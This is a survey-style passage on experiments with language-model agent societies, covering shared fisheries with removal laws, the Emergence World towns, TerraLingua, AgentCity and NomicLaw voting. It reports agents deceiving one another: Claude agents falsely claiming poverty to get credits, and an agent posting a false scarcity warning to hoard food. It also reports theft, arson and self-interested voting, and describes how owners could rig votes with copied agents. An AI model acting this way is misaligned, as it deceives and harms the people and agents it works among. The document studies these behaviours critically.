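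Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs per model in each condition. All five agents in a run used the same model. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the agents had removed some members by law.

| Lake | Maximum stock | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
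| Abundant | Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Scarce | Falls to 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

On the abundant lake, 30 of 40 runs succeeded with the laws, compared with 21 of 40 without them. Among matched pairs of runs, 12 pairs succeeded only with the laws and 3 only without them. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21%, so the improvement could easily be luck.

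The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time without any laws, so it could not improve. These results are consistent with self-government helping agents that can nearly manage without it, but testing this would take many more runs.

On the tight lake, total supply over the 12 rounds just equals what five agents need, so they must save early and waste nothing. Laws did not raise the success rate there. On the scarce lake, the catch eventually supports only four agents, so to avoid starvation the group must either remove someone or find food elsewhere.

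### Three changes to the scarce lake

Rehm tested three changes separately on the scarce lake. The agents reasoned at greater length, started with 100 units in the treasury, or had a single ruler who could enact any valid law without a vote.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Removal laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 |
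| Majority vote with a treasury of 100 | 27.5% | 5 of 49 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 32 of 32 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury gave the same success rate, with 11 successful groups each. All 11 groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had removed members, while 10 of the 11 that succeeded with the treasury kept all five. The shortfall at the lake's lowest level is 7 units a round, so the treasury's 100 units can cover it for 14 rounds. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the money, and five of the eight models never succeeded even with enough to feed everyone.

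The benefit from reasoning seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that reasoning models contribute less in public goods games. The different settings could explain this. In a public goods game, an agent that reasons more may see more clearly that it gains by free riding, whereas Rehm's agents could use the same reasoning to write a law that bound everyone.

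The single ruler did worse than either, and its advantage over majority voting was not statistically significant. But this is weak evidence against concentrated power, because a ruler that reasoned at length might have done better. Groups under a ruler enacted 3.3 laws per run, compared with 10.6 for groups with extended reasoning.

### Why the removal laws failed

Under ordinary majority voting, agents often proposed removing other agents but seldom passed these proposals. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposals would have removed an agent named in the preview, and only 1.6% of those passed. Proposals to limit catches passed 35% of the time.

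Rehm attributes the collapses largely to this voting. Self-interest clearly influenced it. In the scarce-lake runs without extended reasoning, agents that wrote a removal law supported it 66% of the time when the preview named only other agents, but 19% of the time when it named them.

But many of the proposals deserved to fail. A healthy lake could feed four of the five agents even at its lowest level, yet 91 of the 118 laws that named victims on the scarce lake would have removed at least two. The only one of those 91 to pass removed four agents, including its author. It was described as a "fair lottery", but the code ranked the agents by how long they had been in the game, which was presumably equal for all five, so the choice was not random. The voters saw a summary and the names of the four agents, but not the code that chose them.

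To isolate the effect of the ballot, Rehm took a removal law from one of the runs and changed when it would take effect. When the law removed an agent immediately, the preview named that agent and 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal came in a later round, the preview showed no effects and 55% were in favour. Showing voters the code instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions, but the delayed version still had more support. Two-thirds of the agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most knew what the law would do.

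The timing of a removal seems to have mattered more than whether the victim was named. An immediate removal that the preview described only as "1 agent" got 15% approval, compared with 55% for the delayed version. Adding a truthful line that named the future victim lowered approval of the delayed version to 33%, mainly because agents stopped approving their own removal.

Like people, the agents find it easier to accept a harsh rule before they know whom it will hurt, so not all of this is confusion. Deciding that early can be a good way to agree on a fair rule, but a law's author can also use delay to pass a law whose victim anyone could predict. A safer system would simulate each proposed law under several possible futures and show voters who loses in each.

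The wording around the vote mattered even more. In a separate test of 5,760 single ballots, agents facing scarcity accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to look after their own interests lowered it to 2.5%. Telling agents that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the removed agent would not survive reduced it by only 10. Whoever writes the agents' instructions may therefore influence a vote more than the voters do.

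All five voters in each run were copies of one model, and none answered to an owner. Agents representing rival firms might propose different laws and would have stronger reasons to hide what a law does.

### Several centres of decision

In *polycentric governance*, several formally independent decision centres share the work of governing a resource at different levels. Ostrom took the idea from research on American cities, where reformers wanted to merge the many overlapping public agencies into one. Her team studied policing in 80 metropolitan areas and found little duplication. Policing was more efficient in areas where many forces provided direct services such as patrols, and in areas where only a few organisations provided radio communication and crime laboratories.

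The compute pool can follow the same pattern. Suppose the company divides its 30 agents into research, sales and support teams of ten. Each team gets 300 of the 1,000 hours, and the company holds back 100 as a reserve. Research might limit the length of each job, while support gives priority to urgent requests. Each team monitors its own agents and issues its own warnings. The company steps in only when a team needs the reserve, when two teams have a dispute, or when a team fails to control an agent that harms the others.

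Nesting the pool limits the damage one agent can do. A runaway agent could use all 1,000 hours of an undivided pool without limits and stop everyone's work, but in the nested pool it can use at most its team's 300. A team is also more likely to know whether a task needs a ten-hour job.

Dividing the hours can leave one team short while another has hours to spare. If research needs 450 hours and support needs only 150, research can use the entire reserve and still be 50 hours short, while 150 hours in the support pool sit idle. A rule for lending unused hours would fix this, but it would also have to cover what happens when support suddenly needs them back. Teams may also shift their load onto one another, for example by sending their heaviest jobs to the reserve.

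*Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) describes nested governance in Linux, the open-source operating system. Contributors send changes to the maintainer of one part of the system, and the maintainers pass on what they accept to Linus Torvalds, who selects changes for the next release. The shared problem is bad contributions, because a contributor gains status from an accepted change while everyone suffers from its bugs. In 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted bugs on purpose, the project banned every contributor with an email address from that university. Coding agents working on a shared codebase create the same problem, and an operator that cannot tell them apart may also have to penalise every agent from the same source.

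### Which principles have been tested

Pitt and colleagues tested the first six principles on simulated agents. The evidence from language-model agents that share a resource is patchier.

| Principle | Evidence from language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partial: agents could remove members, but no newcomers applied to join |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Partial: agents could change catch limits as the lake shrank, but this rarely saved them |
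| Collective choice | Direct: voting compared with no laws and with a single ruler |
| Monitoring | Little: the software already recorded every catch |
| Graduated sanctions | Partial: sanctions helped, but not in a comparison of graduated and fixed ones |
| Cheap conflict resolution | None in these fisheries |
| The right to organise | Assumed: the experimenter let valid laws stand |
| Nested levels | None in these fisheries |

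Evidence from other settings fills a few gaps. The governance graph of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues moved firms from warnings to fines to suspension, but the experiment did not separate the effect of escalation from that of the penalties themselves. In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, agents reported one another, but they too could see every catch, and monitoring is much harder when agents can hide what they take.

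Other researchers have mostly argued for the principles without testing them. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) calls them "alignment operators", mechanisms that change the interactions between people and AI agents in a firm so that they benefit from cooperating, and builds them into a mathematical theory. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) applies several of the principles to a memory that agents share. In the system it describes, an audit found three plausible but false entries that had stayed in an unsupervised memory file. The new design requires evidence and human approval before a note enters the shared memory, and it keeps corrected entries on record. The idea is sensible, but Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that their records come from one running system and are not a controlled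 comparison.

The experiments also tend to give every agent equal access to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* points out that in practice a few users often have much more control than the rest over both a resource and its rules. In a company's compute pool, the agent that schedules everyone's jobs would have such control from the start.

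## Simulated societies of language-model agents

In the fishery experiments, the researchers chose the problem that needed rules, and the agents made a few decisions each round. Other researchers put language-model agents in a simulated town or landscape, let them talk, work, trade and write, and see which rules and institutions appear. These simulations cover much more of social life than the fishery experiments do, but their results are harder to interpret because many things vary at once.

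### How a generative agent works

A *generative agent* is a language-model agent that simulates believable human behaviour. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 of them in Smallville, a simulated town with a café, a school and shops. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music.

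The model behind the agents, a version of GPT-3.5, could read only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent could not reread its whole life before each decision. Park and colleagues therefore gave each agent a *memory stream*, a dated list of everything it has seen, done and thought, and a *retrieval* function that picks out the memories it needs now. The function gives each memory three scores:

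- Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when it stores the memory.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.

The software rescales each score so that the lowest memory gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then adds the three together. The top memories go into the model's prompt. Suppose a customer asks Isabella, who works at the café, about her plans for Valentine's Day, and she has only three memories:

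| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a party | 24 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2.00 |
| Eating breakfast | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |
| The fridge is empty | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.51 + 0.29 + 0.17 | 0.96 |

The party ranks first although it is her oldest memory. The same scoring applies to norms. If the model rates a rule as mundane and the agent has not needed it for days, the rule may never reach the prompt, and the agent can break it even though it is still in memory.

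*Reflection* turns memories into general conclusions. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model generates three questions about the latest 100 memories and stores the answers as new memories. Without reflection, an agent called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he passed most often, but with reflection he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

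*Planning* keeps behaviour consistent over time. Without a plan, an agent named Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. To make a plan, the model sketches the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. An agent can revise its plan in response to events.

### A day in Smallville

John gets up at seven, has breakfast and asks his son Eddy what he is working on. Eddy describes a composition for his music class and leaves. When Mei comes in and asks about their son, the software retrieves John's conversation with Eddy, and John tells her about the composition. He opens the pharmacy by nine.

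News spreads through the town in the same way. Park and colleagues gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited friends and customers. Maria, who had a secret crush on Klaus, helped her decorate the café and asked him to come to the party with her. Five agents arrived at the right time. The researchers had written Isabella's plan and Maria's crush into the simulation, but not the invitations, the decorating or Maria's date with Klaus.

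To evaluate the agents, 100 people ranked answers from the full agents, from versions with parts of the memory removed, and from human writers by how believable they were. Believability is a sensible test for characters in a game, but a weak test of whether a real town would behave this way, since a believable answer can still be wrong.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a set of course materials, still teaches memory, retrieval and reflection as the core of a generative agent. Researchers also soon applied this design to rules. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) proposed an architecture to let such agents develop norms, and *Project Sid* (2024) had agents in the game Minecraft pay taxes and vote on them.

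In Project Sid's tax experiment, 25 agents paid taxes and voted, three influencers campaigned for or against taxation, and one agent managed the election. For the first ten minutes, a constitution required the taxpayers to put 20% of their goods into community chests every two minutes. They voted on amendments during this period, and the researchers then observed their behavior for another ten minutes. The researchers ran each version four times and left out police to keep the agents simple. The experiment can therefore test whether agents pay a tax without enforcement and whether they respond to a change in the law, but not whether penalties would make them pay.

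### Five towns with the same laws

The company Emergence AI ran a much longer experiment in 2026. It started five copies of a town, each with ten agents and more than 40 locations. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Every agent began with 3 credits, needed credits to recharge its energy, and died if its energy reached zero. The agents could propose new laws at a town hall, and a proposal passed with 70% approval. A separate system agent then carried out the approved proposals, including any that removed a resident.

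The figures for survival and crimes come from the company's own report on *Emergence World*, where a crime is a completed punch, theft or arson. The figures for voting and new constitutional articles come from the technical paper.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
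| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, only about 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | Few votes before the town died out | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | No votes | 0 |

Each row describes a single run. The company says it ran every town "several times" but does not give the number. It reports that the general pattern stayed the same while the figures varied.

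The crime totals are misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. The Gemini town had 683 crimes over 150 agent-days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok town had 183 over at most 40 agent-days, which is also about 4.6, or more if some agents died early. All the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died, so the crime rate alone cannot explain the deaths. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but its agents also failed to do what they needed to stay alive, so the low count is better evidence of inactivity than of respect for the law.

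Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, ranked the models based on the results. The technical paper makes no statistical claims about such a ranking, and its figures complicate the ranking because the town without crimes had the most confirmed lies. Claude agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them a credit, but the town's ledger showed they still had some.

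### Counting lies

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to flag possible deception in the towns' records, then checked each flag against ledgers and logs. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 flags as false claims of poverty and set aside 11 more because the agents had declared those deceptions as experiments. These 29 flags came from only about six episodes, since a lie told to five agents counts as five flags.

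In the Gemini, Grok and mixed towns, the model flagged 52 statements. The researchers confirmed 21 as deception, rejected 14, and could not check the other 17. In some of the rejected cases, the agent had truthfully accused others of theft or arson. A town that used this model as its judge, without the ledger, would have punished some agents for reporting crimes.

The ledger also made it possible to distinguish offers from completed deals. Counting offers alone would have greatly overstated corruption in these elections. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but across all the towns the researchers confirmed only two cases of vote-buying and no completed bribes. In one, the agents exchanged votes without any credits. In the other, the recipient publicly rejected the payment and returned it.

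### What the prompts asked for

The towns' rules forbade violence, theft and arson, but the instructions gave agents reasons to break them. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, then added that physical violence was criminal. One role description told the agent to take what it could, and another recommended physical confrontations. The arson tool came with advice to use it only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

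The crime figures therefore partly measure how each model resolved conflicting instructions. A model that treats the instructions as a role to play may punch other agents more often than a model that gives priority to the law. Businesses are unlikely to tell their purchasing agents that they can regain influence by punching someone, so the counts are weak evidence of how often such agents would break rules at work.

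The voting has a similar problem, because the town already had a town hall, a voting rule and a constitution that made participation a duty. Claude agents cast 332 votes, only about seven of them against, but they were following their prompt, although they had also been instructed not to vote for everything. The agents came up with the laws themselves, including a tax on inaction and a requirement that public research claims be testable, and passed twelve measures on the first day. These results show that the agents could run a legislature they were given, but not whether they would have created one. The researchers also did not measure whether the agents obeyed the articles they passed.

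The company also describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and calls this a milestone. In Rehm's single ballots, however, a short note in the prompt could determine whether most agents accepted their own removal. Mira's one vote therefore cannot show whether it had a settled preference or was responding to the wording of its memories and instructions.

### Did agents learn crime from their neighbours?

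The company's boldest conclusion from the mixed town was that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but the two in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions.

Kade committed all three violations in a single dispute. Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation than like learning a new norm, because Kade acted only against the agent that had harmed it. Nobody burned down houses in the Claude town, so Kade had no similar reason to retaliate there. Chance could also explain part of the difference between the towns. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town, and if it had committed violations at the same rate as in the mixed town, it would still have had about a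 26% chance of committing none. Stronger evidence of learning would be Claude agents starting to steal from neighbours that had not harmed them.

Grok agents changed in the opposite direction, with violations making up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. The technical paper attributes this to the influence of a more peaceful majority. But much of the violence in the Grok town came in chains of retaliation, which began within hours when one agent punched another and the victim hit back. The three Grok agents among the mixed town's ten may simply have had fewer neighbours who retaliated.

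The model alone does not explain the violence either. Flora and Mira, both Gemini agents, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper counts in the mixed town, while the third Gemini agent committed three. These agents had different roles, and the third took fewer actions, so one run is not enough to separate the effects of model, role and circumstances.

The counts also need checking. The company's report lists 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper lists 237. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The company's report ranks the Claude town highest for civic participation, but the paper records more votes in the mixed town.

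An agent's conduct plausibly still depends on its neighbours, since even an agent that only retaliates behaves differently among arsonists. The paper reasonably recommends testing models in the mixtures of agents they will meet in use. It also recommends regimentation, and in this town removing the arson tool would have prevented every fire.

### Writings that outlive their authors

In *TerraLingua*, unlike in Emergence World, where residents could live for the whole run, every agent dies after at most 100 time steps, so a rule can last only if agents pass it on. Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells and lasts up to 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifetimes. Agents eat to gain energy, can spend energy to produce offspring, and can leave texts on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. They all run on the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. *TerraLingua* compares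 eight versions of this world, with five runs of each.

In one version of *TerraLingua*, agents could write texts but not see any afterwards. Groups divided labour less and built up less shared memory, yet these populations lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 when texts were visible. *TerraLingua* suggests that agents coped better with less to read. If so, written rules take up agents' attention as well as guiding them, and designers should consider both effects. Agents that could not see texts still spread norms by talking, though these norms probably faded sooner.

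Agents also disputed one another's visible texts. In one run, an order to report to certain coordinates appeared at step 2,603. At steps 2,699 and 2,707, other texts called for independence and declared such mandates outdated, but by step 2,790 a new one demanded obedience again. No agent lives for more than 100 steps, so the dispute had outlasted the agent that wrote the first order. These texts do not show that any agent obeyed, and agents would have to follow a command for it to become an institution.

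A lasting record can also be false. One agent posted a warning that food was scarce in the south, but wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep others away from the food there. A shared record therefore needs some way to check and correct entries, even those that look helpful.

Groups in the version with abundant food showed the most aggression and territorial conflict, and their populations lasted only 419 steps on average. These agents also remembered 20 steps instead of one, so comparing them with the standard version can't separate the effect of food from the effect of memory. A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same long memory but scarce food, which lasted 755 steps. Abundance still looks harmful, but with only five runs per version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

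Some of the study's evidence for communities partly follows from how the researchers identified them. On average, 41% of a community's members read a given text, compared with 6% of outsiders. But the researchers identified communities from contacts between agents, including exchanges of texts, so members were bound to come across one another's writing more often.

### Agents outside the laboratory

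Moltbook, the social network for agents, is hard to use as evidence of norms, even though its agents have different owners and nobody designed its society as an experiment. Few of its registered agents had posted when researchers counted them, and owners can tell their agents what to write. If an agent scolds another for sharing a dangerous instruction, the reply may reflect a norm among agents, the training of its model or the opinion of its owner. A study would need the agents' instructions as well as their public posts to tell these apart.

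Agents can also organise themselves where nobody planned a society. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had organised themselves on a shared message board in July.

### Stand-ins for people or agents in their own right

The value of a simulation depends on whether its agents stand in for people or for other AI agents. Park and colleagues wanted believable proxies for human behaviour. This use is complicated by the models' training on text about elections, constitutions and revolutions. Simulated citizens who follow a textbook pattern may be repeating what was in the training data, as Barrie and Törnberg suspected of the models in the naming game.

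*Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) models how inequality affects a society's prosperity, how institutions may affect poverty, and which kinds of institution individuals tend to support. Where possible, it compares the results with political and economic theories, a common way of checking a simulation. Agreement with a well-known theory is weaker evidence when the agents are language models, because they may already know the theory. Comparison with new data about people would be more convincing.

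As with the naming game, the objection matters less to someone who has to govern AI agents. They need to know whether the simulated agents resemble the real ones in their models, instructions and incentives. The towns in Emergence World used cheaper models to limit the cost of running them for days, and the technical paper acknowledges that the companies' most capable models might behave differently.

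Simulated agents may also be too alike. Four of the five towns consisted of ten copies of one model, which are likely to overlook the same things. *TerraLingua* gave its agents different personalities, and included traits such as dominance partly because training tends to make language models cooperative. Yet the agents' texts had the same average complexity score, 0.68, with or without personalities. Describing a personality in a prompt may therefore add less variety than a designer hopes. Using models from several companies probably adds more, but makes the results harder to explain.

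The number of runs is a more basic problem. Ten agents in one town affect one another, so each run gives one observation of a society, not ten. If the Claude town had survived three runs out of three, a town with only a 37% chance of survival would still match that result about 5% of the time. Ten survivals out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since a town would need a 74% chance of survival to survive all ten as often. Repeating 15-day runs is slow, so a designer may learn more from many short runs than from a few long ones.

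The best argument for these simulations is that experiments on real societies are riskier and harder to control. *TerraLingua* proposes using simulations to study how misinformation spreads, or to see how a new law changes behaviour before anyone tries it where failure would be harmful. A researcher can change one rule, restart the same society and see what differs, which is impossible with a real market. This is a good reason to run more simulations, but the advantage disappears when a study changes several things at once or reports only one run of each version.

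These simulations mostly support claims about what can happen. A single run is enough to show that an agent with a clean record can steal after provocation, that a town without violence can contain fraud, and that agents can keep arguing about authority after the first agent to claim it has died. Designers should plan for all three. Claims about which model is safest, or how often well-behaved agents start to misbehave, need many more runs and instructions that do not recommend violence.

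## Constitutions, voting and courts for agent collectives

The agents in Emergence World passed laws using a voting procedure that the researchers had chosen. Such procedures belong in an *agent constitution*, the highest-ranking rules of an agent collective, which include the rules for making other rules.

In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) sets four conditions for an agent collective's constitution. It must bind all agents in the collective, whoever built them. It must govern how agents make, amend and repeal lower rules. It must be *entrenched*, meaning harder to change than those lower rules. Something separate from the agents must enforce it while they run.

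An agent constitution differs from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. A collective can use both Constitutional AI, which shapes how one model tends to behave, and an agent constitution, which determines what agents built on many models may do.

Ghoroghi's example is an office building where agents for the operator, the tenants and the electricity grid negotiate over cooling. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, design an economy in which agents with different owners plan and carry out paid work together. The two designs answer the same questions differently:

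| Question | Office building | AgentCity |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes and decides ordinary rules? | The tenants' agent can relax the usual temperature limit by one degree in return for payment | Any working agent can propose with five sponsors, and all working agents vote |
| What ranks above what? | Limits on heat, equipment and power outrank deals between agents | Human-written foundations outrank procedures, which outrank the agents' laws |
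| Who interprets the rules? | Software checks each command, and people hear appeals | Software checks each law, and a human panel decides cases |
| Who amends the highest rules? | Every class of party must consent, and a person must sign | Only people |

Entrenchment protects people who are absent from the negotiation, such as office workers who tolerate heat badly, but it also preserves mistakes. Ghoroghi takes from the economists Buchanan and Tullock the idea that people who disagree about particular outcomes can still agree on rules if they don't yet know which side they will be on. Such agreement may be harder to reach among agents whose principals know they will always be sellers.

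### Searching for better rules

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) had a program search for good rules instead of writing them by hand. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B lived on a 6-by-6 grid in two teams, each gathering materials for a building. Every 10 turns, the game eliminated the agent that had delivered the least, so at most two remained after 40 turns. A constitution was a prioritized list of rules in English, and when two rules applied, agents were to follow the one with higher priority.

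Each society received a score:

score = 0.5 × completion of the buildings + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict

The score cannot fall below 0, and since only two of six agents can survive, it cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Conflict reaches its maximum at ten attacks or thefts, so an eleventh does not lower the score further. A violent constitution could score higher than a peaceful one if it raised completion by more than 40 percentage points.

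The search began with hostile rules. In each of 30 rounds, the program gave a language model existing rules and their results, and tested the model's proposed changes in two games. The program kept three separate populations of constitutions and copied the best fifth of each to a neighbouring population every five rounds. Searches with a single population sometimes got stuck, and one never scored above 0.255.

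| Constitution | Score | Completion | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile: sabotage, hoard, survive | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written in one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The winning constitution had seven rules. The highest-ranked rule required agents to immediately deliver any material their team needed. Lower rules allowed them to announce a location only if it held at least two units they needed, and to attack only if attacked. Agents instructed to be honest would stop to tell everyone about the wood they were carrying, while agents following the winning rules delivered it. Their teammates could predict this without a message.

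The search had advantages in this comparison. The helpful, harmless and honest rules were not specific to this game. Claude wrote rules for the game, but from a prompt that omitted the scoring formula and wrongly stated that agents could carry only one unit at a time. Nobody revised either set after seeing it fail, whereas the search had about 180 games to learn from. The result is good evidence for testing rules before using them, but weaker evidence that people cannot write good ones. Kumar and colleagues did not test agents without a constitution, so we cannot tell how much even the best rules added.

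The 91% completion figure is also puzzling. The eliminations leave the agents 180 turns in total (60 + 50 + 40 + 30), and an agent gathers one unit per turn, so they could gather at most 180 of the 300 units the buildings require. That seems too few for 91% completion. Either agents gathered faster than the paper describes, or completion measures something else.

Kumar and colleagues leave testing the rules in other settings to future work. "Deliver first" would mean little to agents that negotiate contracts, though the preference for concrete instructions over general virtues might carry over. The winning list also falls short of Ghoroghi's definition, because none of its seven rules covers how to change the rules, which was left to the search program.

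### Agents legislate, software executes, people judge

AgentCity divides power among three branches. Suppose an agent proposes to split the translation of a manual into tasks, each with a budget and a deadline. Once the proposal has five sponsors, the agents receive data on past performance, take a preliminary poll, debate for up to three rounds and rank the competing proposals. Software checks that the winning proposal complies with the constitution, for example by staying within budget. A clerk agent then turns it into a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a public ledger.

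Agents bid for the tasks, and software scores each bid 60% on quality and 40% on price. A panel of people can freeze agents, take their owners' deposits and amend the constitution, but it cannot propose new laws. The legislators cannot execute their own laws, and the software cannot alter those laws.

The agents have less self-government than this suggests. Through their legislature, they decide what work to do and on what terms, but they cannot change the voting procedure or the way the system calculates their reputations. The system also supplies four clerk agents that register members, run debates, present evidence and draft contracts. Ruan and Zhang assume that these clerks are trustworthy, although a corrupt one could influence a vote by choosing what the voters see.

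Ruan and Zhang published the design in April 2026 while their main experiment was still running, so the paper contains predictions instead of results. The experiment compares four arrangements of 200 agents, from no rules to the full system. Ruan and Zhang predict that the full system will complete more than 80% of its project milestones and that ungoverned agents will complete fewer than 40%. Fixed rules replace the human panel in the experiment, so even a success would not show that human judges could keep up.

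Ruan and Zhang argue that people can follow what such a society does because its laws are public programs, even though the agents' reasoning is opaque. But people may be unable to read all the laws. Ruan and Zhang themselves say that nobody can inspect every link between the agents' software services once there are far more than 1,000 of them. Publishing the links does not give anyone the time to inspect them all. An entrenched limit on the number of laws in force might help people understand the society more than publication does, though it would restrict what the agents could organise.

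### Voting and copied voters

Ruan and Zhang cite a survey of 52 designs for groups of language-model agents, in which 68% let one agent decide or simply counted first choices. Counting first choices can select an option that most voters like least. Suppose nine agents choose a rule for sharing computing time:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equal limits | Mixed system | Auction |
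| 3 | Auction | Mixed system | Equal limits |
| 2 | Mixed system | Auction | Equal limits |

Equal limits get the most first-choice votes, but five of the nine agents rank them last. AgentCity uses *Copeland's method*, which compares the options in pairs and chooses the one that wins the most comparisons. The mixed system wins because it beats equal limits by 5 to 4 and the auction by 6 to 3.

Now suppose the owner of one agent that prefers equal limits registers two copies of it. Equal limits then beat both alternatives by 6 to 5. AgentCity gives each agent one vote, so anyone who can easily create agents can create a majority. At least 60% of agents must take part, but copies can help meet that threshold too.

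Ruan and Zhang have two main defences against owners who vote through several copies of an agent. Each agent must pay a deposit when it registers, which makes copies expensive to maintain, although a well-behaved owner presumably gets the money back. Software also flags agents that submit suspiciously similar rankings. This would catch careless owners, but a more careful owner could tell the copies to rank the same winner first and shuffle the rest. The software could also flag honest agents with different owners if they rank alike because they run on the same model. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may escape detection.

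AgentCity already records each agent's owner, so it could give votes to owners instead of agents. Copying an agent would then add no votes, though an owner might still get extra votes by registering through several companies. Voters may also misstate their preferences. As Ruan and Zhang note, a theorem proves that every deterministic voting rule without a dictator can reward them for doing so.

### Lawmaking as a contest

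*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) tested how language models behave as legislators. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule for a dilemma about regulating AI, defended it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. Each group consisted of either five copies of one model or ten different models, all with open weights.

In the mixed groups, models voted for themselves between 3% and 44% of the time. Among copies, the rate was often higher, reaching 87% for Llama 2. When agents had the chance to vote for someone who had earlier voted for them, they did so 16% of the time in mixed groups and 45% among copies. DeepSeek-R1 won the most rounds in the mixed groups, 21 of 120, and 30 rounds had no winner.

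Hota and Jokinen attribute these differences to the variety of models, but the groups also differed in size. An agent voting at random would choose itself 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% of the time in a group of ten. Group size fully explains another reported difference, which is in the share of possible voting links that agents used. If each agent casts one vote, that share is 1/4 in a group of five and 1/9 in a group of ten, matching the reported 0.25 and 0.11.

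The scoring also rewarded deadlock. A winning author received 10 points, but if nobody won, every agent received 5. Ten agents that all voted for themselves would receive 50 points in total, compared with 10 if they agreed on a law. The agents may therefore have voted for themselves because of the scoring, and a legislature designed to produce agreement should not reward its members for deadlock.

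### Seven governments as ways of working

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) turns seven historical governments into procedures for teams of agents. In the version based on China's Tang dynasty, a planner drafts a solution, a reviewer approves it or sends it back, and six ministries carry it out in parallel. In the Athenian version, seven citizens vote on a proposal.

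Fei and colleagues tested each procedure and a single agent on two sets of tasks, using three models. The first set has 23 short tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars, and the second has 104 longer ones. Each cell gives the average score, in per cent, on the short tasks and then on the longer ones.

| Procedure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 / 45.0 | 21.7 / 47.3 | 63.8 / 20.0 |
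| Qin-Han China: chain of officials | 79.5 / 49.8 | 30.2 / 55.0 | 65.3 / 25.4 |
| Soviet: chain of officials | 61.6 / 47.1 | 8.7 / 55.5 | 63.4 / 23.6 |
| Mongol: chain of officials | 59.3 / 46.7 | 67.3 / 51.4 | 46.3 / 23.6 |
| Tang China: one reviewer | 88.2 / 44.9 | 21.6 / 49.5 | 27.2 / 21.9 |
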